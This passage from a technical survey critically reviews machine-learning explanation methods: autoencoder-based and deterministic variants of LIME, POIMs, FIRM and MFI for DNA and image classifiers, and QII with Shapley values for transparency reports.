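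A trained nonlinear autoencoder might avoid the problem, but it isn't guaranteed to. Any continuous encoder that outputs fewer numbers than it receives must give some different inputs the same code. Training constrains only the codes of real records and slightly noisy copies of them, so the code of a distant point such as (3, −3) could fall anywhere, including next to the code of x. Close to the data, denoising may encourage the error, because the network has to turn a noisy record such as (0.1, −0.1) back into (0, 0), and an easy way to do that is to give both the same code. An autoencoder that has learned the manifold therefore describes well where a point lies along it, but not necessarily how far away from it the point is.

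The decoder could help detect implausible points in the pool, although ALIME does not use it after training. In the example, the best decoder turns the code of (1, 1) back into (1, 1), but it turns the code of (1, −1) into (0, 0), an error of 1.41. Discarding pool points with large reconstruction errors would remove most of the implausible ones.

*LioNets* (2021) provides some evidence that encoding changes neighbourhoods considerably in practice. It reports the distances from an input to the neighbours that LIME generated for it, before and after encoding. The distribution changed greatly, and most of the encoded distances fell between 0.2 and 0.5. However, the encoder was part of the explained network, not a separate autoencoder, and a change in distances does not show which set of distances is better.

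### Tests on three medical datasets

Shankaranarayana and Runje compared ALIME with LIME on public records of 699 breast cancer patients, 155 hepatitis patients and 583 liver patients. For each dataset, they trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 30 neurons on 70% of the records. The networks' accuracies on the remaining records were 0.95, 0.87 and 0.83 respectively.

They measured fidelity in two ways and averaged each over all test patients. The first was R², which is 1 if the surrogate exactly reproduces the model's outputs on the generated points and 0 if it does no better than a constant. The second was the squared error between the surrogate and the model at the patient's own record. To measure stability, they picked one test patient at random, ran each method ten times and calculated each coefficient's standard deviation, both as is and divided by the coefficient's mean.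 They repeated all these measurements with different numbers of generated points.

ALIME did better than LIME on all four measures and all three datasets. The paper presents these results only as plots, so the size of the improvements is hard to judge.

Each method's R² is computed on the points that method generated, so the two values are not directly comparable. The squared error at the patient's record is a fairer comparison, but a surrogate can match the model at one point and still have the wrong coefficients. A high R² is also weak evidence that the coefficients are right. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found that LIME's R² stayed almost constant when the features were represented differently, even though the importance LIME assigned to them changed.

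The stability test uses the absolute values of the coefficients, which hides changes of sign. If a coefficient is +0.2 in five runs and −0.2 in the other five, the feature raises the risk of disease in half the explanations and lowers it in the other half. But the standard deviation of the absolute values is zero, so the test counts the coefficient as perfectly stable.

ALIME is model-agnostic by definition, but the evidence that it improves on LIME comes from one small type of network, which may have been an easy case. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* describes an experiment in which the R² of LIME's linear surrogate often fell below 0.2 when the network had three or more hidden layers. ALIME's surrogate is also linear, so it may have the same difficulty. A later repair, HF-LIME, was tested more broadly, and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that it had lower errors than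 LIME for three kinds of classifier, including a random forest. Shankaranarayana and Runje themselves called for a more thorough analysis, with theory and more types of data.

ALIME also requires the model's training records, or similar ones, to train its autoencoder, and an outside auditor may not have them.

### DLIME and perfect repeatability

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) removed the randomness altogether. The method starts with each training record as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, stopping at two for each of the paper's datasets. To explain a prediction for a patient, it finds the most similar training record and fits a linear regression to the cluster containing that record.

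They used the same three medical datasets as Shankaranarayana and Runje, and explained one random test patient ten times for each model. They then compared the sets of features that appeared in the explanations, using the Jaccard distance:

1 − (number of features in both sets) / (number of features in either set).

DLIME's distance was always 0 because the method has no randomness. LIME's average distance ranged from 9% to 18% when the model was a random forest and from 39% to 58% when it was a neural network. This large difference in instability between models is another reason for caution about ALIME's results on a single network.

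Zafar and Khan did not measure fidelity, and there are reasons to doubt that their explanations are faithful to the model. With two clusters, a patient's neighbourhood is about half the dataset on average. That can still be very few patients. Only 80 hepatitis records were complete, and Zafar and Khan used 80% of them for training, so an average cluster had 32 patients from whom to estimate the effects of up to 19 features. They acknowledge that small datasets may make the explanations less accurate.

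The paper is also unclear about what the regression does. The text describes fitting the model's predictions, but the printed algorithm fits the distances between patients and never queries the model. Knab and colleagues interpret the distances as weights. If the regression instead gives every record equal weight, as the text suggests, all patients assigned to a cluster receive the same coefficients, and the explanation is hardly local.

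### A decision tree as the surrogate

Ranjbar and Safabakhsh (2022), in *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME*, kept ALIME's measure of closeness and replaced its linear surrogate with a decision tree. Because ALIME's code was not public, they wrote their own version, with a pool of 10,000 points for tabular data and a logistic regression as the linear surrogate. Their version computes the weights from distances, as the original paper describes.

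They defined fidelity as the share of test cases for which the surrogate and the model predict the same class. In the abstract, they claim significant results for the tree on fidelity, but the linear surrogate did at least as well on every dataset. On the liver data, the linear surrogate's best score was 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the tree. Both reached 1.0 on the hepatitis data. On the *adult* income data, the linear surrogate scored 0.794 and the tree 0.789. About three-quarters of the people in that dataset have incomes of $50,000 or less, so a surrogate that always predicted the lower income class might have done about as well as either.

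Over 20 runs, the linear surrogate's main features were much more consistent than the tree's on the adult data, but less consistent on the liver data.

Ranjbar and Safabakhsh also extended the method to text, using XLNet, a large language network that they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They generated altered reviews by replacing, inserting or deleting words. To measure closeness, they replaced the autoencoder with Sentence-BERT, which turns a text into 768 numbers. The linear surrogate agreed with XLNet on 93 of 100 reviews, and the tree surrogate on 92.

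The tree's advantage was with human readers. Evaluators familiar with machine learning saw 20 cases from each dataset, with one of the two types of explanation, and guessed the label of each case.

| Dataset | Correct guesses with linear explanations | Correct guesses with decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 37% | 62% |
| Liver patients | 72% | 52% |
| Hepatitis | 37% | 72% |
| Adult | 51% | 85% |
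| Film reviews | 50% | 72% |

With the linear explanations, the evaluators did worse than coin-flipping on two datasets, probably because they could not work out the model's prediction from them. These explanations listed only the five highest and five lowest coefficients, which was not enough to determine the prediction even if every coefficient was right. With a tree, a reader can follow the branches to a definite answer. As with anchors, being able to apply an explanation to a case seems to matter at least as much as a small gain in fidelity.

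### Generating plausible samples

ALIME filters random points, few of which may be realistic. In *VAE-LIME*, Schockaert, Macher and Schmitz (2020) generate realistic samples directly. They wanted to explain a model that predicts the temperature of the molten iron from a blast furnace. A furnace's measurements are strongly correlated, so changing them independently gives combinations that could not occur in a real furnace.

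They use a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which encodes each input as a small normal distribution of codes instead of a single point. An extra penalty during training keeps these distributions close to a standard normal distribution, so a random code near the code of a real record usually decodes to something realistic. An ordinary autoencoder has no such penalty, and a random code may decode to nonsense.

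VAE-LIME encodes the input, draws random codes around the input's code, decodes them into full records and queries the model on these records. It then fits a linear regression that gives more weight to records whose codes are closer to the input's. In the example with income and spending, the decoder only produces points where the two are equal, so (1, −1) never appears.

This creates a different difficulty, because the regression cannot separate the effects of income and spending if they are equal in every sample. A model that uses only income and one that uses only spending can then give the same outputs and get the same explanation. In real data the correlation is not perfect, but the stronger it is, the harder the two effects are to tell apart. An explanation method has to accept either some unrealistic samples or some confusion between correlated features.

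Schockaert and colleagues compared VAE-LIME with LIME on 50 predictions and found that VAE-LIME had better fidelity. They again showed this only in plots and measured fidelity on each method's own samples. A proper evaluation would need an explanation known to be correct for comparison, so they planned to try the method on models simple enough to read. They warned that good results there could encourage premature optimism, because such models are less complex.

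Other researchers have developed the idea further. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) adapts LIME and ALIME to draw samples in a VAE's code and explain decisions using attributes the user chooses. For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) fills the hidden regions with realistic content instead of grey, which improved the explanations on its test measure but took more computation than LIME. For text, *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model fill the gaps left by deleted words, so every sample is a fluent sentence.

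### How the repairs compare

Few studies have tested these repairs against one another. Knab and colleagues note that researchers who compare a new variant with earlier ones often choose S-LIME or BayLIME, which have public code. *BayLIME* (2020) does not compare its method directly with ALIME or DLIME. The stated reason is that BayLIME can use prior knowledge about the features, which the other two cannot.

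*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, from March 2026, is the broadest comparison so far that includes DLIME, with eight datasets and a neural network of four hidden layers. It does not include ALIME or VAE-LIME. It was written to promote another variant, which has the highest fidelity on six of the datasets, but its results for the existing methods are still informative. The table shows R² for plain LIME and four variants that keep a linear surrogate. GMM-LIME draws samples from clusters fitted to the data, and MeLIME draws them from a model of the data, which can be a VAE. GLIME, introduced in *GLIME* (2023), draws samples close to the input instead of reducing the weight of distant ones afterwards.

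| Dataset | LIME | DLIME | GMM-LIME | MeLIME | GLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.435 | 0.621 | 0.547 | 0.825 |
| Iris flowers | 0.554 | 0.563 | 0.545 | 0.630 | 0.640 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.320 | 0.435 | 0.420 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.285 | 0.215 | 0.514 | 0.510 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.410 | 0.335 | 0.355 | 0.590 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.260 | 0.295 | 0.415 | 0.465 |
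| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.775 | 0.812 | 0.907 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.751 | 0.798 | 0.808 | 0.913 |

DLIME was perfectly stable but fitted worse than plain LIME on four of the eight datasets. It also had little room to improve stability, because plain LIME already scored at least 0.98 out of 1. This score is the average cosine similarity between the coefficients from different runs, a much less strict measure than the Jaccard distance that Zafar and Khan used. For example, if the coefficients of three features are 1, 0.10 and 0.09 in one run and 1, 0.09 and 0.10 in the next, the cosine similarity is 0.9999. But the second feature in a list of the top two would change, giving a Jaccard distance of 67%. Whether LIME has a serious stability problem therefore depends partly on whether users read the list of features or the whole set of coefficients.

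BayLIME is meant to make explanations more consistent, but it was less stable than plain LIME on all eight datasets, although it ran without the prior knowledge that is supposed to give it an advantage. A change meant to improve LIME can thus lose its reported benefit when other researchers test it under different conditions, and nobody has yet tested ALIME's advantage over LIME in this way.

The methods in the table most similar to ALIME and VAE-LIME are MeLIME and GMM-LIME, which sample according to the data. MeLIME fitted better than plain LIME on five of the eight datasets, and GMM-LIME on only one. GLIME, which does not learn what real records look like, fitted better than plain LIME on all eight. In this comparison, sampling near the input improved the fit more reliably than making the samples resemble the data.

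## MFI: importance as the average output when a feature is fixed

MFI averages a model's outputs while one feature stays fixed. The idea comes from computational biology, where researchers wanted to know which stretches of DNA a classifier had learned to recognise. The original measure worked for only one type of classifier, and two later generalisations removed its restrictions.

### A measure for DNA classifiers

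Sonnenburg, Zien and colleagues (2008), in *POIMs*, studied support vector machines that find signals in DNA, such as splice sites, the points where a cell cuts and rejoins its copy of a gene. A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and a *k-mer* is a substring of k letters. These classifiers compare two sequences by counting the k-mers that they share at the same positions. Such a machine stores weights for its training examples, not for features, but for this type of comparison the analyst can convert them into a weight w for every k-mer at every position. The score of a sequence x is then a sum,

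s(x) = b + Σ w(y, i),

over every k-mer y that occurs in x at some position i, up to a maximum length. The constant b is the same for all sequences.

The weights are a poor guide to importance because k-mers overlap. If TAC occurs at position 1, then TA also occurs at position 1 and AC at position 2, and all their weights enter the score. Sonnenburg and colleagues therefore measure the total effect of a k-mer z at position j:

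Q(z, j) = E[s(X) | X[j] = z] − E[s(X)].

Here X is a random sequence, and X[j] = z means that z occurs at position j. The first term is the average score of sequences with z at position j, and the second is the average score of all sequences. A table of these values for all k-mers and positions is a *positional oligomer importance matrix*, or POIM.

An invented model scores sequences of three letters. It adds 2 if TA occurs at position 1 and 1 if AC occurs at position 2, and nothing else affects the score. If all letters are equally likely, the average score is 2/16 + 1/16, or about 0.19.

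| k-mer and position | Weight in the model | Average score when present | Importance Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC at 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| TA at 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.06 |
| AC at 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.31 |
| A at 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

TAC has no weight of its own but the highest importance, because a sequence that contains it gets both bonuses.

In one test, Sonnenburg and colleagues planted the motifs GATTACA and AGTAGTG at fixed positions in 1,000 of 11,000 random sequences. A summary of the POIMs showed the correct position and length of both motifs, even after the researchers replaced two of the seven letters in each with random ones. The classifier's raw weights pointed to shorter k-mers. On real DNA from a roundworm, the POIMs revealed a signal about 43 letters before the splice site. It matched a known sequence that marks the other end of the stretch that the cell cuts out.

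Computing a POIM by brute force means averaging over every possible sequence, of which there are about 10^30 for a length of 50 letters. Sonnenburg and colleagues avoid this because the score is a sum of k-mer weights, so the terms for k-mers that do not overlap with z cancel out. Their method therefore works only if the input is a sequence, the score is such a sum and the analyst can read the weights. The tables also quickly become too large to read as k grows. There are 1,024 possible 5-mers at each position and more than a million 10-mers, and Vidovic, Görnitz and colleagues (2015), in *SVM2Motif*, put the practical limit for inspecting them by eye at about k = 5.

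### From DNA to any feature

Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, extended the idea to other kinds of data and model. In their measure, known as FIRM, a feature f is any function that turns an input into a number. It could return a person's age, the brightness of a pixel, or 1 if two conditions hold together and 0 otherwise. (In this literature f is a feature and s is the model, whereas f was the model in the sections on LIME.)

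FIRM has two steps. The first is to find the average output for each value t of the feature:

q_f(t) = E[s(X) | f(X) = t].

The second is to take the standard deviation of q_f(f(X)) over random inputs X. If the average output is the same whatever value the feature has, the feature's importance is zero.

For k-mers, FIRM equals the POIM value multiplied by a factor that depends on how common the k-mer is. In the three-letter example, TA scores 0.53 and TAC 0.35, which reverses their order under POIM. TAC has the larger effect where it occurs, but it occurs in only one sequence in 64, so it accounts for less of the overall variation in the score.

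FIRM is defined for any model that returns a number, regardless of the learning method. It can also score features that the model does not use. In one experiment, Zien and colleagues planted GATTACA in 2,500 sequences, usually with one wrong letter, and trained a support vector machine to distinguish them from 2,500 random sequences. Because the exact motif was rare, its weight in the classifier was erratic. FIRM still ranked it as the most important 7-mer across the region where they had planted it, because the classifier had learned many of its shorter pieces. FIRM can also give a high score to a feature that the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one that the model uses. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should do this.

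Zien and colleagues call FIRM infeasible to compute in general and give formulas only for special cases. For instance, they approximate it from the model's derivatives when the inputs are normally distributed, and they give exact formulas for linear models with certain kinds of input. They considered estimating the averages from data, but a dataset may contain too few records with a given feature value. FIRM was thus model-agnostic by definition, but in practice the analyst usually needed to know something about the model's form.

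### The definition of MFI

Vidovic and colleagues got around the shortage of records by sampling, since an analyst with black-box access can generate more inputs. This removes the last requirement on the learning method. But the result describes how the model behaves on the generated inputs, which may not resemble real ones.

They define MFI as

S(t) = E[s(X)φ(X) | f(X) = t],

where

- X is a random input from the sampling distribution
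- s(X) is the model's output for that input
- f(X) is the value of the feature, and t is the value at which the analyst fixes it
- φ(X), which they call the "explanation mode", is a second function of the input that multiplies the output
- E is the average over all random inputs for which f(X) = t.

The choice of φ and f determines whether MFI explains one prediction or the model as a whole. In *instance-based* mode, φ(X) is always 1, so it has no effect. To explain why a model classified an image as an 8, the analyst lets f pick out one pixel and sets t to that pixel's value in the image. S(t) is the average output over random images with the same value at that pixel. Repeating this for every pixel gives a map of each pixel's importance.

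In the loan example for anchor-LIME, the precision of each single condition is an MFI score if s is 1 for a rejection and 0 otherwise, and each feature records whether a condition holds. The scores are 0.86 for low income, 0.74 for a short time in the job and 0.52 for renting.

The example also shows why a single score is hard to interpret. To judge whether renting's score of 0.52 is large or small, the reader needs to know that the model rejects 40% of all samples. Unlike POIMs, MFI as defined does not subtract this baseline, but the ranking of features is unaffected because the baseline is the same for all of them.

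In *model-based* mode, f is constant, so the average runs over all random inputs, and φ represents the feature of interest. For DNA, φ(X) is 1 if a particular k-mer occurs at a particular position and 0 otherwise. S is then the average score of the sequences with that k-mer there, multiplied by the probability that it occurs there. For images, φ(X) is the image itself, so each pixel's brightness is compared with the output.

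An analyst who draws inputs at random may need a great many to find matches. A given 7-mer occurs at a given position in one random sequence out of 16,384, so 10,000 sequences would usually contain at most one match. If the letters are independent, she can instead write the 7-mer into every sequence at that position and get the same average from far fewer queries.

### An error in the printed estimator

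The 2016 paper also gives a formula for estimating MFI from samples. It averages s(z)φ(z) over the samples z for which f(z) = t and subtracts μ_s·μ_φ, the product of the average output and the average of φ over the same samples.

In instance-based mode, this formula gives zero for every feature of every model. If φ is 1 for every sample, the average of s·φ is μ_s and μ_φ is 1, so the estimate is μ_s − μ_s·1 = 0. Taking more samples does not change this, although the paper states that the estimate approaches S(t) as the number of samples grows.

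The subtraction does make sense in model-based mode, where it restores the baseline. For TA in the three-letter example, the average of s·φ is 2.25/16 and the product of the means is 0.1875/16. The difference, 2.0625/16, is the POIM value multiplied by the probability of TA. The printed formula therefore estimates a covariance, which is useful for explaining a whole model but is not the quantity in the definition.

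The printed formula for single predictions would have produced blank maps, but the published maps highlight particular pixels, so the experiments probably did not use it. The README of the paper's code repository, *MFI*, describes a demonstration that computes instance-based scores for a digit classifier. *ML2Motif* (Vidovic, Kloft and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up from the same group, repeats the definition of MFI under the name gPOIM and prints the estimator without the subtraction. That version is correct in both modes, so it is the better one to implement.

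### Features that matter only together

Vidovic and colleagues claim that MFI can detect features that seem unimportant by themselves and affect the output only through interactions with others. We can test this with a very small model, s = x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Changing the sign of either feature always reverses the sign of the output, so both features are important.

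If the analyst fixes x1 at 1 or −1, the output equals x2 or −x2, and either way it averages 0. The same happens if she fixes x2 instead. MFI therefore gives both features the same score as a feature the model doesn't use. If she fixes both, the average is 1 or −1, depending on whether their signs match.

Plain MFI can therefore find this interaction only if the analyst treats the pair as a single feature, so she has to suspect that pair or test every pair. An image of 256 pixels has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million triples. If a model multiplied ten such features together, fixing any nine of them would still give an average of 0.

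Real data can have this structure. Sonnenburg and colleagues mention proteins in which a positively and a negatively charged building block can swap places, so what matters is whether the two charges differ. The 2017 paper is more cautious about the plain measure than the 2016 paper, and lists as a shortcoming that the measure ignores non-linear correlations between features.

### What kernel MFI adds

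The 2016 paper's claim about interactions rests mainly on a second measure, *kernel MFI*. A kernel in this sense is a function that measures how similar two values are. The analyst draws many inputs and compares every pair of them twice, first by the model's output and then by the feature. If the feature affects the output, pairs with similar feature values should tend to have similar outputs. Kernel MFI is the covariance between these two kinds of similarity:

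S⁺(t) = Cov[k(s(X), s(·)), l(φ(X), φ(·)) | f(X) = t],

where k is the kernel for outputs, l is the kernel for features, and the dots stand for the other inputs in the comparison. Vidovic and colleagues use it only in model-based mode. In instance-based mode φ is constant, so all pairs are equally similar and the covariance is zero.

The paper relates kernel MFI to the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), an existing measure of whether two quantities are statistically dependent. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the quantities are independent, so it can detect a feature that changes the spread of the outputs but not their average. Plain MFI cannot detect such a feature.

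The paper writes HSIC as tr(KL), the sum of the products of matching entries in two tables of similarities, K for outputs and L for features. This is correct only if the analyst first subtracts the row and column averages from at least one of the tables. Otherwise common kernels, which are never negative, give a positive total even for a feature unrelated to the output. The usual estimate, given in *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022), includes this step.

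The simplest kernel, which returns 1 if two values are equal and 0 if they differ, illustrates what kernel MFI adds. With this kernel, HSIC is the sum of (P(a, b) − P(a)·P(b))² over all combinations of a feature value a and an output b. The table shows HSIC for the product model and for a variant in which x1 is 1 or 2, with equal probability, instead of 1 or −1.

| Model | Feature | Average output when fixed | HSIC |
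|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2, with both ±1 | x1 | 0 for either value | 0 |
| x1·x2, with both ±1 | x1 and x2 as a pair | 1 or −1 | 0.125 |
| x1·x2, with x1 = 1 or 2 and x2 = ±1 | x1 | 0 for either value | 0.125 |
| x1·x2, with x1 = 1 or 2 and x2 = ±1 | x2 | 1.5 or −1.5 | 0.125 |

In the variant, x1 determines the size of the output and x2 determines its sign. The average output is 0 for either value of x1, so plain MFI misses x1. But the outputs are ±1 for one value of x1 and ±2 for the other, and HSIC detects the difference. The claim about interactions is true for a feature like this, but in the original model it is false even for kernel MFI. There, the output is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the value of x1, so no measure that compares the output with one feature at a time can detect x1.

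Novello and colleagues show the same limit with a model of three inputs, two of which matter only in combination. Using 10,000 samples, they found an HSIC of less than 0.00001 for each of the two and 0.0029 for the pair. However, a pair's HSIC also includes each input's individual effect. Pairs that contained the third input, which has a strong effect of its own, scored 0.0136 without any pairwise interaction. Novello and colleagues therefore use a special kernel to subtract the individual effects.

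They applied this to photographs, dividing each into 49 patches and blacking out random sets of patches. With so few patches, they could check all 1,176 pairs. For a picture of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. They chose such pictures by hand and note that not every image has significant interactions.

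### Handwritten digits and blurred pixels

Vidovic and colleagues tested kernel MFI on images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. They trained two classifiers to distinguish 3s from 8s. One was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and the other was a small convolutional network, which detects local patterns by sliding filters across the image. They used 1,000 samples for each explanation. For both classifiers, the most important pixels included the strokes that close the open side of a 3 and turn it into an 8.

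One test of the rankings blurred pixels one after another, starting with the most important, and measured how quickly each classifier's performance fell. It fell much faster than when pixels were blurred in random order, so the rankings contain real information about both classifiers.

Beating a random order is a weak test, though. Many pixels near the edge of a digit image are nearly always blank, and blurring them changes nothing, so any method that prefers the middle of the image should pass. The paper does not compare MFI with another explanation method. Novello and colleagues ran a harder test of HSIC on 1,000 photographs, measuring how far a network's score fell as they removed the most important regions. Their method got 0.106 on this measure for one common network, against 0.186 for LIME (lower is better). When they instead added regions to a blank image, their method did about as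 well as LIME, and another method, RISE, did better than both. These results support HSIC as a measure of importance, but their method hides parts of one photograph, whereas kernel MFI looks for pixels that matter in general.

The instance-based maps explain individual decisions, including mistakes. Vidovic and colleagues show five digits, of which the support vector machine classified only the first two correctly. The pixels that turn a 3 into an 8 again had high importance. The machine misclassified the last three digits as 3s because these pixels were blank.

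The 2016 paper does not say how the researchers drew the random digit images, which could make a large difference. ML2Motif defines X as uniformly distributed. This gives ordinary-looking strings of letters for DNA, but images drawn this way look like television static. The score of a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel is a constant plus weighted similarities to its training examples. Static may resemble none of these examples, and then the output is nearly constant and fixing one pixel hardly changes it. Drawing the images from real digits would avoid this, but then neighbouring pixels would be correlated.

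### Two motifs in synthetic DNA

Vidovic and colleagues planted two motifs in random DNA sequences: GGCCGTAAA at position 11 and TTTCACGTTGA at position 24. The 2017 paper describes the experiment in more detail. A quarter of the 10,000 training sequences contained both motifs, and the support vector machine reached 98.63% accuracy. The researchers used 10,000 random samples to explain its predictions for four test sequences, one for each combination of true and predicted class.

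In the correctly classified positive sequence, the letters of the two motifs stood out. The explanations also account for the two errors. The classifier wrongly rejected one sequence because random changes had damaged its motifs too much. It wrongly accepted another that contained only one motif, because it gave that motif enough weight to accept the sequence. The training data had paired the motifs, but the classifier had not learned to require both.

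This is a favourable case for MFI. The classifier is the type that Sonnenburg and colleagues designed POIMs for. Its score is a sum, so each motif raises the average by itself. Neither the DNA nor the digit experiments include a feature known to matter only through an interaction, so they do not test that claim.

### Running time and the 2017 follow-up

Vidovic and colleagues found that the results settled after relatively few samples, but that the running time grew "almost exponentially" as they added more. They recommended 500 to 2,000 samples for the digits. Going by its formula, kernel MFI's running time should grow with the square of the sample size, because it compares every sample with every other. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 samples raises the number of entries in each table of comparisons from one million to four million. Plain MFI needs only an average, so its running time should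 grow in proportion to the number of samples.

Results that have stopped changing can still be wrong. ML2Motif has a better check, which compares the sampled POIM with the exact one available for a support vector machine on DNA. With 1,000 samples, the average distance between the two was below 0.001. The 2017 paper covers only plain MFI, not the kernel version.

The follow-up also used MFI to recover a known motif from human splice sites. The researchers computed the table of scores for a trained classifier, then fitted a short motif to reproduce it. They rated this motif's similarity to the one in a reference database, with 100 as a perfect match. MEME is a standard program that searches for motifs directly in the sequences.

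| Training sequences | MEME | Support vector machine, exact POIM | Support vector machine, sampled | Convolutional network, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 89.31 | 98.77 | 98.97 | 98.94 |
| 6,000 | 94.70 | 99.42 | 99.45 | 99.44 |
| 30,000 | not finished after 20 hours | 99.39 | 99.54 | 99.56 |

Sampling worked as well as the exact calculation, and equally well for the convolutional network, which has no table of k-mer weights to read. This is the best evidence that MFI works without knowledge of the learning method. However, all the models had learned a short motif at a fixed position, which suits a measure based on averages.

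In the last experiment, which had no known answer, Vidovic and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes. The motifs they extracted consisted almost entirely of the letter G, and ranking test sequences by just two of these motifs gave better results than an earlier published classifier. They concluded that runs of G are "the key for understanding enhancers". The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that runs of G separate the enhancers from the other sequences in this dataset. The cause could be biological or could be how the dataset's creators chose the comparison sequences, and MFI would give the same scores either way.

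## QII: measuring influence by changing inputs

In its simplest form, QII (quantitative input influence) replaces one feature with a random value and keeps all the others the same. If the model's decisions change, the feature influenced them. This is the reverse of MFI, which fixes one feature and lets all the others vary at random. Datta and colleagues designed QII for "transparency reports", in which an organisation or a regulator states which inputs affected a system's decisions and by how much.

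QII can find features that MFI misses, such as x1 in the product model s = x1·x2. QII starts from an actual input, say one with both features at 1 and an output of 1. Replacing x1 with 1 or −1 at random lowers the average output to 0, so x1 has an influence of 1.

### Replacing one feature

Datta and colleagues use the example of a moving company whose hiring model's inputs include each applicant's gender and weight-lifting ability. The two are correlated, but which one the model uses matters legally, because the company might be able to defend a strength requirement as a business necessity.

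Suppose half the applicants are women, 20% of the women and 60% of the men can lift heavy weights, and the model hires exactly those who can. (These figures are invented.) Gender is then strongly associated with being hired, although the model ignores it. An analyst with black-box access replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random one, and the model still hires 20% of the women. She then replaces each woman's lifting ability with that of a random applicant, and the model hires 40% of the women.

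QII uses *intervention*, overwriting a feature's value while leaving all other features unchanged. The alternative, *conditioning*, uses only inputs where the feature has a given value, so correlated features shift with it. FIRM uses conditioning, so it can give a high score to a feature that the model does not use.

The influence of feature i is

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ).

The *quantity of interest*, Q, is a number that summarises some aspect of the model's behaviour. X is a random input, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same input with feature i taken from a second, independently drawn input. Datta and colleagues call the difference Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ) the *unary QII* of feature i. If Q is the share of women hired, gender has an influence of 0 and lifting ability has an influence of 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. The influence of lifting ability is negative because the women's actual lifting abilities lower their hiring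 rate.

By changing Q, the analyst can use the same formula for a different question:

| Question | Quantity of interest | Actual value | After replacing lifting ability | Influence of lifting ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model reject this woman, who cannot lift? | Her chance of being hired | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| What affects the hiring of women? | Share of women hired | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
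| What causes the gap between women and men? | Difference between their hiring rates | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| What affects hiring overall? | Share of all applicants hired | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Gender has an influence of 0 in every row. In the third row, applicants stay in their original groups even when the analyst overwrites their recorded gender.

The influence in the last row is zero, even though lifting ability is the only feature the model uses, because the replacement helps some applicants and harms equally many others. Datta and colleagues avoid this cancellation by measuring a feature's overall importance as the probability that replacing it changes a random person's decision. For lifting ability this is 0.48. For a specific person, they measure the probability that the replacement changes the decision she received.

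Under the "80% rule" in US employment practice, the selection rate for a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for others. The women's rate here is a third of the men's. Datta and colleagues measure the gap as a difference because a ratio becomes unstable when few people are selected. QII identifies lifting ability as the cause of the gap, but whether the company may require it is a legal question.

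For a model that returns a number instead of a decision, the influence is the average change in that number. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) uses this version to find which facts about a film most influence the rating predicted for a particular user.

### When no single feature has any influence

Unary QII is often zero for every feature. Datta and colleagues calculated it for 19,537 people in the *adult* census data, and for more than half of them, replacing any one feature's value would not have changed the model's prediction.

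The QII paper illustrates this with a classifier that accepts only people who are old and have a high income. If a young person with a low income is rejected, changing only her age or only her income doesn't change the decision, because she still fails the other condition. Both features contribute to the rejection, but the analyst has to change them together to see their influence.

*Set QII* therefore replaces several features at once:

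ι(S) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ₛUₛ),

where S is a set of features. The analyst takes all the new values in S from the same random record, so a new age comes with the income of someone of that age. The replaced values are realistic as a group, although they may not fit the features she leaves alone.

A set's influence does not show how much each member contributed. *Marginal QII* measures what feature i adds to a set S that the analyst has already replaced:

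ι(i, S) = ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S).

For the young person on a low income, replacing age adds influence only if the analyst has already replaced her income. A feature's marginal influence therefore depends on which other features have already been replaced, and a report needs a way to combine the different values.

### The Shapley value

Datta and colleagues combine them with the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Game theorists also use it to measure voting power, which can differ greatly from the number of votes. In US presidential elections, for example, California has many more electors than Pennsylvania, but Pennsylvania is more likely to decide the result.

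In this theory, a *game* assigns a number to every set of players. The features are the players here, and the number is the set's influence. The analyst replaces the features one at a time in some order and credits each with the change it adds. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all n! possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [ι(P ∪ {i}) − ι(P)],

where the sum runs over all orders and P is the set of features that come before i.

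Shapley proved that this is the only formula with four properties:

- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every set have the same value.
- *Dummy*: a feature that adds nothing to any set has a value of zero.
- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the influence of all the features together.
- *Additivity*: if one game is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values in those two.

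Datta and colleagues accept the first three but write that additivity "makes little intuitive sense" for QII. It would imply, for instance, that multiplying Q by a constant multiplies every influence by the same constant, which they find hard to justify. This is a weak example, because expressing Q as a percentage instead of a fraction multiplies it by 100, and the influences should grow by the same factor. Efficiency already requires this of their total.

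The QII paper instead relies on a 1985 theorem by H. Peyton Young, which replaces additivity and dummy with *monotonicity*. If a feature adds at least as much to every set in one game as in another, its value in the first game must be at least as high. So if gender has a consistently larger effect on one loan decision than on another, it should have a higher value in the report on the first decision. Again, only the Shapley value satisfies symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity. Young's theorem gives a better reason for using the formula, but the formula still satisfies additivity, whether or not the analyst wants that property.

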